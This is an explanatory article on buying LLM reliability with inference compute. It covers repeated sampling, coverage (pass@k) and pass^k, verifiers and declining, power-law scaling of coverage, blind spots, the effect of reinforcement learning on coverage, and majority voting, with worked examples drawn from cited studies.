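# Repeated sampling and selection: buying reliability with inference compute

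## What it means to buy reliability with repeated attempts

Repeated sampling means giving an AI system the same task several times and using a rule to select one of the results. A language model's output is partly random, so two runs on the same task usually differ, and one can be right when the other is wrong. Each extra run uses more inference compute, which is the computing power needed to run a model rather than train it. The hope is that the extra runs lower the error rate.

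### One bug, ten attempts

An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a file editor and a terminal. If an agent fixes a particular software bug correctly 30% of the time and is run ten times from scratch, there are three questions to ask: whether any of the ten fixes is correct, whether the system can pick out a correct one, and how often the fix it delivers is wrong. A good answer to one of these questions guarantees little about the others.

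An *attempt* is one complete try at a task. *Pass@1* is the chance that a single attempt is correct, here 30%. *Coverage*, also written pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives coverage from the chance that every attempt fails. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For our bug, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.7^10, or about 0.03, so coverage is about 97%.

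The 97% applies to a single bug that the agent has a 30% chance of solving on each attempt. If the chances only average 30% across a collection of bugs, the agent solves less than 97% of them, because the hard ones stay unsolved however often it tries.

Coverage alone also doesn't improve reliability, since choosing one of the ten fixes at random still succeeds only 30% of the time. A *selector* is any rule that chooses which attempt to deliver, and it determines where the success rate falls between 30% and 97%. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) treats coverage and the ability to identify the good candidate as separate resources: more sampling increases coverage, but identifying the good candidate requires an extra signal, such as running the code or checking a proof.

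Selectors come in three main kinds. A vote delivers the answer that occurs most often among the attempts. A score ranks the attempts, usually with another model as the judge, and delivers the top one. A test runs each attempt against some check, such as a program's test suite, and delivers one that passes. A selector that accepts or rejects each attempt by itself, as a test does, is a *verifier*. (Many papers use that word for scorers too.)

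Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, tested a setup close to ours on real bugs. They drew 16 attempts from two Qwen3 models at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports from open-source projects. Several selectors then chose from the same 16, and hidden tests determined whether the chosen fix was right. Two code changes rarely match exactly, so the vote selected the change most similar to the other 15. For the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the code and wrote new tests for the bug. For the plain score, GPT-5 read the bug report and the change and estimated whether the change was correct. For the checklist score, Claude first wrote a list of requirements specific to that codebase, and GPT-5 marked each change against it.

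| How the fix was chosen | Qwen3-32B: bugs fixed | Share of possible gain | Qwen3-Coder: bugs fixed | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 0% | 39.6% | 0% |
| Similarity vote | 33.2% | 37% | 47.6% | 31% |
| Generated tests | 33.6% | 38% | 49.0% | 36% |
| Judge's score | 37.1% | 50% | 50.2% | 41% |
| Checklist score | 40.6% | 63% | 54.2% | 56% |
| Perfect selector (coverage) | 51.4% | 100% | 65.6% | 100% |

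The *selection gap* is coverage minus the selector's success rate. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) call it the generation-verification gap in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. For Qwen3-32B with the checklist, it is 10.8 points. *Gap recovery*, labeled "share of possible gain" in the table, is the fraction of the difference between pass@1 and coverage that the selector gains.

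Coverage was 51.4%, well below the 98% that 16 attempts at 22.6% would have given if all 500 bugs had been equally hard for Qwen3-32B. Every selector except the vote used a model from outside the Qwen3 family, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are stronger than Qwen3-32B. Part of the gain therefore comes from the stronger models, and only the vote row shows what Qwen3-32B can do with its own attempts alone.

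### When the system may decline

The *delivered error rate* is the share of delivered results that are wrong. For a system that always delivers something, it is 100% minus the success rate. The checklist selector, for example, succeeds on 40.6% of bugs, so 59.4% of its fixes are wrong. If a system can decline to answer, the two rates need not add up to 100%.

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) counts a declined task as a failure, so the success rate is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt, times the share of accepted attempts that are correct. The error rate among delivered answers depends only on that share. If p is the chance that an attempt is correct, τ the chance that the verifier accepts a correct attempt, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one, then a single attempt is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted, whether correct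 or not, with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). Iyengar proves that if the system makes k attempts and delivers a random accepted one, its success rate is (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k).

Put our bug into this formula with two invented verifiers. The lenient one accepts 90% of correct fixes and 10% of wrong ones. The strict one accepts only half of the correct fixes, but just 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 bugs like ours:

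| Verifier | Attempts | Right fix | Wrong fix | Declined | Delivered error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 30 | 70 | 0 | 70% |
| Lenient | 1 | 27 | 7 | 66 | 21% |
| Lenient | 10 | 78 | 20 | 2 | 21% |
| Strict | 1 | 15 | 1 | 84 | 4% |
| Strict | 10 | 78 | 4 | 18 | 4% |

With the lenient verifier, going from one attempt to ten nearly triples the right fixes. It nearly triples the wrong ones too, and the delivered error rate does not move. All of the improvement in trustworthiness comes from the check. What the extra attempts buy is the freedom to use a stricter check: with one attempt, the strict verifier throws away half of the agent's successes, while with ten it delivers as many right fixes as the lenient one and a fifth as many wrong ones. This is probably the most defensible sense in which repeated attempts buy reliability. (The arithmetic assumes independent attempts and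 equally hard bugs. On a mixed set the delivered error rate can climb with k, as hard bugs get more chances to slip a wrong fix through.)

Iyengar finds the same pattern in real data. One bug-fixing agent resolved 32.5% of SWE-Bench Verified issues with a single attempt. Adding a verifier, a model that blocked fixes it rated below 0.5, cut this to 25.1%, because it rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar's planning method, which chooses a threshold for each number of attempts, used no verifier with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

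Work at Google shows most clearly how far the two measures can diverge in practice. In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025) ran an internal repair agent 20 times on each of 174 human-reported bugs. Pass@1 was 11.3%, and coverage at 20 attempts was 27%. They then added two filters. Before any repair, a model read only the bug report and dropped the bugs that the agent seemed unlikely to fix, which left 39. After the repair, regression tests removed broken changes, and a second model wrote requirements for a correct fix and judged each change against them. The strictest setting kept only the top tenth of changes by the judge's score.

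Changes for 12 bugs survived the strictest filter, and 53% of them were right. A developer who looks at one unfiltered attempt per bug gets about 20 working fixes and about 154 failures. With the strictest filter, the developer gets about six of each. The share of changes that are wrong falls from nearly 90% to under 50%, but two thirds of the working fixes are lost. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a wrong fix burdens the person who has to read it, compared with the harm of leaving a bug open. The 53% is only a rough figure because 12 bugs is a tiny sample.

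### One success in ten, or ten in ten

Coverage counts a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter measure, *pass^k* ("pass hat k"), which is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. The benchmark tests customer service agents that change orders and flight bookings for simulated customers. If attempts at a single task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k is p^k. For our bug, ten attempts give a coverage of 97% but a pass^10 of 0.3^10, or about 0.0006%.

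The right metric depends on whether the user can discard failed attempts. A proposed code change stays in a sandbox until somebody merges it, so nine bad ones do no harm if the tenth is good and the selector finds it. When an agent refunds the wrong customer, the attempt can't be discarded because the refund has already been issued. For tasks like this, the agent needs to succeed consistently, which is what pass^k measures.

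To estimate either measure, an evaluator runs a task n times, counts c successes, and asks what share of all possible groups of k runs would qualify:

- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. An agent that succeeds in six of 20 runs on a task gets a pass@3 of 68% and a pass^3 of 1.8%. Evaluators then average these scores over tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, does this with 20 runs on each of 507 tasks.

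Averages over many tasks are less extreme than the single-bug example suggests. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the original τ-bench tests, solved about 61% of retail tasks in one attempt and about 25% in all eight attempts. If the tasks had all been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2%. Uneven difficulty lowers coverage and raises pass^k because the model nearly always solves some tasks and almost never solves others.

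The gap persists in newer models. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, scores fall by a factor of two to three when agents must succeed on all three attempts rather than at least one. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which covers multi-stage data analysis, reports corresponding scores of 54% and 31% for GLM-5.3-Flash on one group of 48 tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task of two benchmarks. It measures the consistency of outcomes as the average of (2p − 1)², which is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. Our bug would score 0.16. Consistency stayed low across all the models, and the smaller ones were often as consistent as the larger ones or more so.

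Repeated sampling, though, depends on inconsistency, because a selector has nothing to choose between when all of an agent's attempts end the same way. On another group of 18 tasks in *DMAIC-Bench*, GLM-5.3-Flash scored zero on both measures, so three attempts did no better than one. A *blind spot* is a task that the model has no chance of solving, however often it tries.

We can also measure the consistency of the whole system, including the selector. Our agent with ten attempts and the strict verifier succeeds 78% of the time, so the chance that this combined system succeeds ten times in a row is still under 10%. That is much higher than 0.0006%, but far below what an unattended customer service desk would need.

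### Cheap copies and scarce reviewers

Trading compute for reliability looks especially attractive in AI research, because adding another agent takes only more compute, while adding another expert to read the results takes years of training. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a team working with Anthropic set nine Claude agents to work in parallel on the open alignment problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

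AI companies already have more work to review than before. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot keep pace. Making ten attempts at a task without a selector would make this worse, because someone would have to read ten results instead of one.

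More output can also make each item harder to judge at a glance. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) models journal peer review, in which editors use a paper's visible features to decide how much reviewing it deserves. When papers become easier to produce, weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones more closely, and those features become less informative. This result is theoretical, but the same worry applies to many machine-written experiments that all look competent.

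How much reliability matters depends on whether a person checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a person who approves each result can catch errors, which is why coding assistants spread widely despite making them. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision. A selector that replaces some of that person's checking has to catch the failures the person would have caught. Wen and colleagues chose a problem that a program could score automatically, but they still expect the main difficulty in such research to shift from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimize without overfitting.

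## How the chance of at least one correct attempt grows

Coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is correct, is the upper limit on any selector's accuracy. It rises quickly with extra attempts on a single task, but far more slowly across a collection of tasks.

### A single task

If an agent solves a task 5% of the time, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a coverage of about 51% after 14 attempts and 99% after 90. Each extra attempt multiplies the chance that every attempt fails by 0.95, so that chance falls exponentially.

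Reaching a target coverage c takes k = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p) attempts. For 99% coverage and a small p, this is roughly 4.6/p, so dividing p by ten multiplies the required attempts by about ten. At p = 0.5%, 99% coverage takes 919 attempts, and at p = 0.01% it takes about 46,000.

The formula assumes that p is the same for every attempt and that no attempt influences another. This holds when a fixed model starts from the same prompt each time, but not when an agent reads its earlier failures before trying again.

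### Estimating coverage from a limited number of runs

Evaluators don't know p in advance, so they estimate coverage from c successes in n runs. The standard estimator, 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). That paper introduced Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with unit tests.

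Two simpler methods each have a flaw. An evaluator could make exactly k attempts and record whether any of them worked, but this yields a single yes or no per task, which is very noisy. Or the evaluator could estimate p as c/n and put it into 1 − (1 − p)^k, but this underestimates coverage on average. Suppose one of 20 runs succeeded and we want the coverage at ten attempts. The second method gives 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. But if we pick ten of the 20 runs at random, we include the successful one half the time, so the estimator gives 50%. The second method gives a lower number because it in effect draws runs with replacement, so it can count the same failure several times.

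The estimator is unbiased because any k of the n independent runs are also k independent attempts. Averaging over all groups of k keeps the expected value right and removes much of the noise. Chen and colleagues used 200 runs per problem to estimate coverage at up to 100 attempts. With their 12-billion-parameter Codex model, coverage rose from 28.8% at one attempt to 70.2% at 100.

Coverage also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. For a smaller Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt but 0.8 for 100 attempts, since varied attempts are more useful when only one has to work. An evaluator who chooses the temperature for pass@1 and then samples the model many times will probably understate its coverage.

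### Ten thousand attempts

In 2024 it was still common to give a model one attempt at each problem. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000. They used two sets of math word problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH), math problems with formal proofs in the language Lean (MiniF2F), competitive programming problems (CodeContests), and 300 real software bugs (SWE-bench Lite). Two Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at each problem in the first four sets. On SWE-bench Lite, where one attempt is a whole agent run, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts per bug.

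Coverage kept rising with more attempts on all five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Lite it rose from 15.9% to 56%, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. The smaller Llama model reached 82.9% on MATH with 100 attempts and 98.4% with 10,000. Some of the steepest gains came from very weak models. Pythia-160M's coverage on MATH rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000.

The fitted curve was c ≈ exp(a·k^b), where c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and both a and b are negative. Once coverage is high, the unsolved share falls roughly as a power of k. The fit was good for most models and tasks but visibly worse on MiniF2F. Brown and colleagues also found that models from the same family have coverage curves of nearly the same shape, shifted sideways when attempts are plotted on a logarithmic axis. A stronger model in the family reaches a given coverage with fewer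 attempts, but moving from one level of coverage to another takes about the same multiple of attempts for both strong and weak models.

Several cheap attempts could also beat one expensive attempt. At 2024 prices, five DeepSeek attempts per bug solved 29.6% of the benchmark for a total of $10.80. One attempt per bug solved 24.0% with GPT-4o for $39 and 26.7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for $51. This comparison favors repeated sampling, though, because the benchmark's own tests identified the working fix among DeepSeek's five attempts, and a user with a new bug has no such tests.

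The model size that gives higher coverage for a fixed amount of computation depends on the task. The 8-billion-parameter Llama had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter one on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F, but the larger model almost always did better on CodeContests.

### Why the average improves so slowly

If failure falls exponentially on every task, each extra attempt should remove a fixed fraction of the remaining failures. These curves are puzzling because they follow a power law, where removing a fixed fraction requires doubling the attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues examined the Pythia models' attempts at 128 MATH problems and found that failure falls exponentially on each problem, while the average across problems follows a power law.

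Coverage, the average chance of at least one correct attempt per task, grows more slowly than the average success rate suggests because tasks vary widely in difficulty. Chen and colleagues print three HumanEval problems that Codex solved on 90%, 17% and 0.5% of attempts. After 100 attempts, Codex is almost certain to have solved the first two at least once, but has only a 39% chance of having solved the third. Coverage across the three is therefore about 80%. If Codex had solved each of them at their average rate of 36%, coverage would be almost exactly 100%.

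The expected share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^k · f(p) over all success rates p from 0 to 1, where f(p) is the density of tasks with success rate p. For large k, the factor (1 − p)^k is close to zero unless p is around 1/k or smaller. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of tasks with a success rate below 1/k, and the shape of the curve at large k depends only on how many tasks are nearly impossible.

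Schaeffer and colleagues make this exact by showing that if the density f(p) behaves like C·p^(b−1) near zero, for positive constants C and b, then −log(coverage) approaches C·Γ(b)·k^(−b), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When the unsolved share is small, −log(coverage) is nearly equal to it. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b can arise only if the density has this form near zero. If every task in a benchmark has a success rate of at least 1%, for example, there is no power law at large k, and a few hundred attempts solve nearly every task.

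Suppose success rates across tasks follow a Beta(0.5, 1) distribution, which has density 0.5/√p. The mean success rate is one third, but this average can mislead because many tasks are much harder. The share of tasks with a success rate below x is √x, so 10% of tasks are below 1%, and 1% are below 0.01%. After k independent attempts per task, the expected share of tasks with no correct attempt is Γ(1.5)·Γ(k + 1)/Γ(k + 1.5), or about 0.886/√k for large k.

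| Attempts per task | Unsolved, success rates spread as Beta(0.5, 1) | Unsolved, every task at one third |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 8.8% | effectively 0 |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | effectively 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | effectively 0 |

Both collections look identical to someone who measures only pass@1. The spread-out one is also fairly realistic. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts its unsolved share falls by a factor of ten, and over the same range the smaller Llama's unsolved share on MATH fell from 17.1% to 1.6%, a factor of eleven. (The last figure rests on two problems out of 128.)

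With exponent b, halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, or four times as many when b is 0.5. Measured exponents can be much lower. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) estimated 0.34 for a small Llama model on HumanEval and 0.12 for DeepSeek on SWE-bench Lite, which imply about 8 and 320 times as many attempts per halving. The estimate for DeepSeek fits the original data, in which going from one attempt to 250 reduced the unsolved share of bugs from 84% to 44%.

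The link between difficulty and coverage also reduces the compute needed for forecasting. An evaluator can fit a distribution to the single-attempt success rates and compute the coverage curve from it, instead of sampling every problem thousands of times and extending the curve. On synthetic data with a known exponent, Schaeffer and colleagues found that this method cut the relative error about tenfold, equivalent to saving two to four orders of magnitude of inference compute.

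A power law's exponent describes a model on a particular set of tasks and probably won't carry over to another set. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because benchmark designers deliberately choose tasks that vary widely in difficulty, and partly because researchers take more interest in tidy patterns. A company's backlog of bugs may have far more or far fewer impossible items than a benchmark.

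### Blind spots

If a model has blind spots, meaning tasks on which its chance of success is exactly zero, coverage cannot follow a power law all the way to 100%. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* proves that the average failure rate after k attempts is the sum of two parts. The first is the share of tasks that are blind spots, which more attempts cannot reduce. The second comes from tasks with a small but positive chance of success that have failed every time so far, and it shrinks to zero as k grows. Coverage therefore approaches a ceiling of 100% minus the share of blind spots.

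It's hard to tell where coverage tops out, because a blind spot and a very hard task look the same until the first success. After n straight failures, success rates up to about 3/n are still plausible, since a task with that rate fails n times in a row about 5% of the time. Even 10,000 straight failures are consistent with a success rate of 0.03%. A flat stretch in a coverage curve therefore gives only an upper bound on the share of blind spots. For example, GPT-5.4 nano's coverage on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 79.0% at eight attempts to 79.2% at 16, so blind spots make up at most about 21% of those tasks.

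Whether strict blind spots exist depends on the sampling method. As Brown and colleagues note, a model that gives every possible text some probability would reach perfect coverage with unlimited attempts. Many evaluations use nucleus sampling, which discards the least likely words at each step and so can make some solutions unreachable. The distinction hardly matters in practice, because a task with a success rate of one in a billion is a blind spot at any budget a user could afford. None of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts per problem, perhaps because their training data contained little code.

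Faulty tests can also count correct attempts as failures. The only GSM8K problem that the larger Llama model never solved in 10,000 attempts had a wrong answer in the key. On CodeContests, Brown and colleagues ran known correct solutions through the tests, and for 35 of 122 problems some of those solutions failed. Some tests accept only one of several valid outputs, so a correct attempt fails if it produces a different one.

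### Lucky guesses

Short answers, by contrast, inflate coverage because guesses can match them by chance. On a multiple-choice question with four options, ten random guesses include the right one 94% of the time. Answers on the American math competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would cover 23% of the problems in 256 attempts and 63% in 1,000. Real models guess better than that because they can often narrow down an answer without solving the problem.

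The best check is to read the reasoning behind the correct answers. Brown and colleagues did this for 105 correct GSM8K answers from the smaller Llama model and found sound reasoning in over 90%. On the hardest problems, which the model solved on at most 10% of attempts, the reasoning was sound in 11 of 15 cases, and three of the other four came from the problem whose answer key was wrong. So most of the coverage on GSM8K comes from sound reasoning. These were grade-school problems, though, and the risk of lucky guesses grows with harder problems and more attempts, because one correct guess is enough to count a problem as solved.

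Correct code and formal proofs are much harder to guess, so coverage is more trustworthy for them, although wrong programs can still pass their tests.

### Does reinforcement learning narrow coverage?

Most current reasoning models are trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and an algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. This training reliably raises pass@1. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether it also lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

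They compared models before and after this training on math, code and visual reasoning. The math models were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The trained versions were ahead at one attempt, but the originals caught up and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one math benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 attempts each. In a separate experiment, they followed a 7-billion-parameter model through a training run on 2,000 competition problems, with 821 more held back for testing:

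| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | Test problems: pass@1 | Test problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Over the first 150 training steps, pass@1 on the test problems more than doubles, while coverage at 256 attempts drops by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rises by three points and coverage falls by four. The early drop also depends on the algorithm. Of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, one ended with slightly higher coverage than the original model at 256 attempts on both sets of problems.

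Their histograms of success rates show that training moves many problems from low success rates to rates near 100%, but moves some to zero. The first group raises the average, while the second lowers coverage at large k. Suppose, for example, that a model solves one problem on 20% of attempts and another on 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. The average success rate rises from 11% to 45%, but the untrained model has higher coverage at nine or more attempts.

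Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the reversal, although the original model's more random output could produce more of them. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on AIME problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time, excluding those that looked easy to guess. The original model had at least one sound solution for five of six such problems, and the trained model for four of six. This sample is tiny, but code, where guessing is much harder, showed the same pattern. Yue and colleagues also raised the trained model's temperature to match the original's variety, and it still trailed at large k, so lower randomness isn't the whole cause either.

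The stronger claim, that training adds nothing new, is more doubtful. Of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the original also solved. But in a group of coding problems, the trained model solved one that the original did not. The original may still have had a small chance of solving that problem, even though no correct solution appeared in its samples.

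Later work suggests that the effect of training on coverage depends on which problems are used. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that the model became able to solve some it initially couldn't, but lost the ability to solve a growing number of others as training went on. Updating the model only on problems with no successes in eight tries raised coverage at 256 attempts above the original model's, whereas training on easier problems could lower it. This suggests that much of the loss comes from continuing to train on problems the model can already solve.

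According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), training helps where the model's most frequent answer is already correct and harms where the correct answer appears in only a minority of attempts. Repeated attempts are worth the compute in exactly those minority cases. The evidence covers a single model family and two math benchmarks.

Researchers also disagree about longer training. Liu and colleagues argued that ProRL, a method of prolonged reinforcement learning, widens what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of the original model even at large k. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) reconciles this with the reversal that Yue and colleagues saw. Under the paper's assumptions, the original model must overtake the trained one if training lowers success rates on the very hard problems, but need not otherwise. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*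 (2026), a survey, similarly holds that training mostly sharpens what a model can already do but may unlock new behavior near the edge of its ability.

The reversal matters little to most users. Someone who makes eight attempts will nearly always do better with the trained model, and correct answers that turn up once in 256 attempts are hard to pick out anyway. The reversal matters more for proof search and similar work, where a reliable checker makes hundreds of attempts worthwhile and a higher pass@1 is only weak evidence that a model is the better choice.

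### Dropping tasks once they are solved

The costs so far assume k attempts at every task, even those the agent solved on the first try. With a reliable check, the system can stop working on a task as soon as an attempt passes. Meir and colleagues study a simple version called Reset-and-Discard, which gives every task one attempt, drops the solved tasks, and repeats with the rest. Coverage after n rounds is the same as with n attempts at every task, but the system makes fewer attempts because it retries only unsolved tasks. The expected number of attempts for N tasks is N times the sum of (1 − pass@k) for k from 0 to n − 1, where pass@0 is zero.

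For the Beta(0.5, 1) tasks, if sampling stops on each task once it has a correct attempt, 100 rounds take about 17 attempts per task instead of 100, and 10,000 rounds take about 176 instead of 10,000. Most attempts in a uniform scheme therefore go to tasks that are already solved.

The order of attempts also matters when the budget is limited. Meir and colleagues prove that moving to another task after every failure is the best policy among those that use independent attempts and no advance knowledge of the difficulties, because each failure is evidence that a task is hard. A fresh Beta(0.5, 1) task has a one-in-three chance of success, but after ten failures the chance on the next attempt is about 4%, and after 100 it is about 0.5%. Staying with each task until it is solved works badly when the exponent of the power law is below one, because the average number of attempts to solve a random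 task is then infinite, and sooner or later a nearly impossible task uses up the whole budget.

Reset-and-Discard was tested on the SWE-bench Lite attempts that Brown and colleagues had released, excluding 34 bugs whose tests gave inconsistent results. It needed 922 attempts to solve a quarter of the remaining 266 bugs, while staying with each bug until it was solved took 16,165. Across all the coverage targets, Reset-and-Discard reduced the number of attempts needed by a factor of 17 to 36.

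However, that baseline is weak. The 922 attempts amount to about four rounds, and four attempts at every bug would have taken 1,064, so the saving over a uniform scheme is only about 13%. Dropping solved tasks saves a lot when most tasks get solved, as in the Beta example, and little when most stay unsolved. It also makes the check's mistakes matter more, because a wrong attempt that passes permanently removes its task from the queue.

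The tasks still unsolved after many attempts are a mix of very hard ones and the model's blind spots, and another attempt by the same model is a poor use of money on either. Meir and colleagues recommend running a small, cheap model first and sending only the tasks it leaves unsolved to a larger one.

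## Majority voting on answers and on steps

Majority voting picks the correct answer only if it appears more often than any other, whereas coverage requires it to appear at least once. Voting needs no test, judge or second model, so it takes less compute than any other selector.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how the size of a jury affects its chance of reaching the right verdict by majority. He assumed that there are two possible verdicts, that every juror picks the right one with the same probability p, and that the jurors err independently. If p is above one half, the jury's chance of being right rises toward 100% as it grows. Adding jurors lowers that chance toward zero if p is below one half, so the best jury is then a single person.

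If each of n votes is independently right with probability p, and n is odd, the majority is right with probability equal to the sum of C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j) over all j from (n + 1)/2 to n. When p is 60%, the majority of 11 votes is right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 votes about 98%. When p is 40%, these figures are about 25% and 2%.

Repeated attempts by one model at one question fit most of these premises well, because they are independent and all have the same p. But p is below one half on some questions, and on those questions each extra vote makes the result worse.

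Most questions also have more than two possible answers, so the correct answer only needs more votes than the most common wrong one. It can win even if the model gives it on only 30% of attempts, as long as the wrong answers are spread out enough. The table shows how often the vote is right for four invented questions, with ties broken at random.

| Chance of each answer | 1 vote | 11 votes | 101 votes |
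|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 60%, wrong 40% | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| Correct 40%, wrong 60% | 40% | 25% | 2% |
| Correct 30%, fourteen wrong answers at 5% each | 30% | 71% | over 99% |
| Correct 30%, one wrong answer at 40%, six at 5% each | 30% | 34% | 11% |

On the last question, accuracy rises a little at first, because voting filters out the scattered errors, and then falls as the 40% answer wins the vote more often. Someone who tried 11 votes, saw an improvement and moved to 101 would get lower accuracy than with a single attempt.

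### Where more votes lead

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) prove in *Inference Scaling Laws* that, as the number of votes grows, majority voting settles on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct. An answer's probability is the total probability of all the lines of reasoning that end in it. Accuracy on a set of questions therefore converges to the share of questions on which the most probable answer is correct. The remaining difference shrinks exponentially, at least as fast as c^(−n), where n is the number of votes and c is a constant above 1.

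This limit can be far below coverage. If a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts and gives the same wrong answer on 20%, a large batch will almost certainly include a correct answer, but majority voting will almost never select it.

Exponential convergence can still be slow when two answers are nearly tied, because the constant c is then close to 1. If the correct answer has a 30% chance and its best rival 5%, a few dozen votes are enough to pick the correct answer reliably. If the rival has a 28% chance, it still finishes ahead about one time in five after 1,000 votes. On a benchmark, most of the gain therefore comes early, and the slow gains after that come from a few questions where the top answers are nearly tied.

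Wu and colleagues saw the leveling off in practice with Pythia models on GSM8K. They used a weighted vote, in which each answer counts in proportion to a score from another model. With a small compute budget, the smaller Pythia models did better because they could generate more answers for the vote. Once their accuracy stopped rising, the larger models overtook them.

### Self-consistency

Voting became a standard technique for language models in 2022. Researchers had recently found that models do better on math problems when worked examples in the prompt lead them to write out their reasoning before answering. They usually generated a single solution by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable next word at every step. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) instead sampled 40 solutions, ignored the reasoning and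 returned the most frequent final answer. They called the method self-consistency.

The gains were large for such a simple change. Google's PaLM-540B went from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, averaged over ten runs, and a version of GPT-3 went from 60.1% to 78.0%. LaMDA-137B went from only 17.1% with greedy decoding to 27.7% with voting, though Condorcet's two-answer theorem would lead us to expect little from a voter that weak. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer even when they differ, while faulty ones tend to reach different answers. Arithmetic problems have many possible wrong answers, so the wrong votes can be spread among them.

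Majority voting did not help when the model could not do the task at all. UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, scored zero at joining the last letters of four words, both without voting and with 40 votes.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability that the model assigned to its own solution. With PaLM-540B on GSM8K, this gave 74.1% accuracy, no better than counting every vote equally, because the probabilities were nearly the same for all solutions.

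Self-consistency works directly only if the system can detect when two answers are the same. This is easy for a number or a multiple-choice letter but hard for a proof, an essay or a code change, which is why Raghavendra and colleagues had to vote by similarity in their experiment on software bugs.

### When the favorite answer is wrong

Several studies from 2026 tested for the harm that the convergence theorem predicts. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Each model answered every question at least 64 times, and Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of a 64-vote majority with that of a single attempt on each question. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

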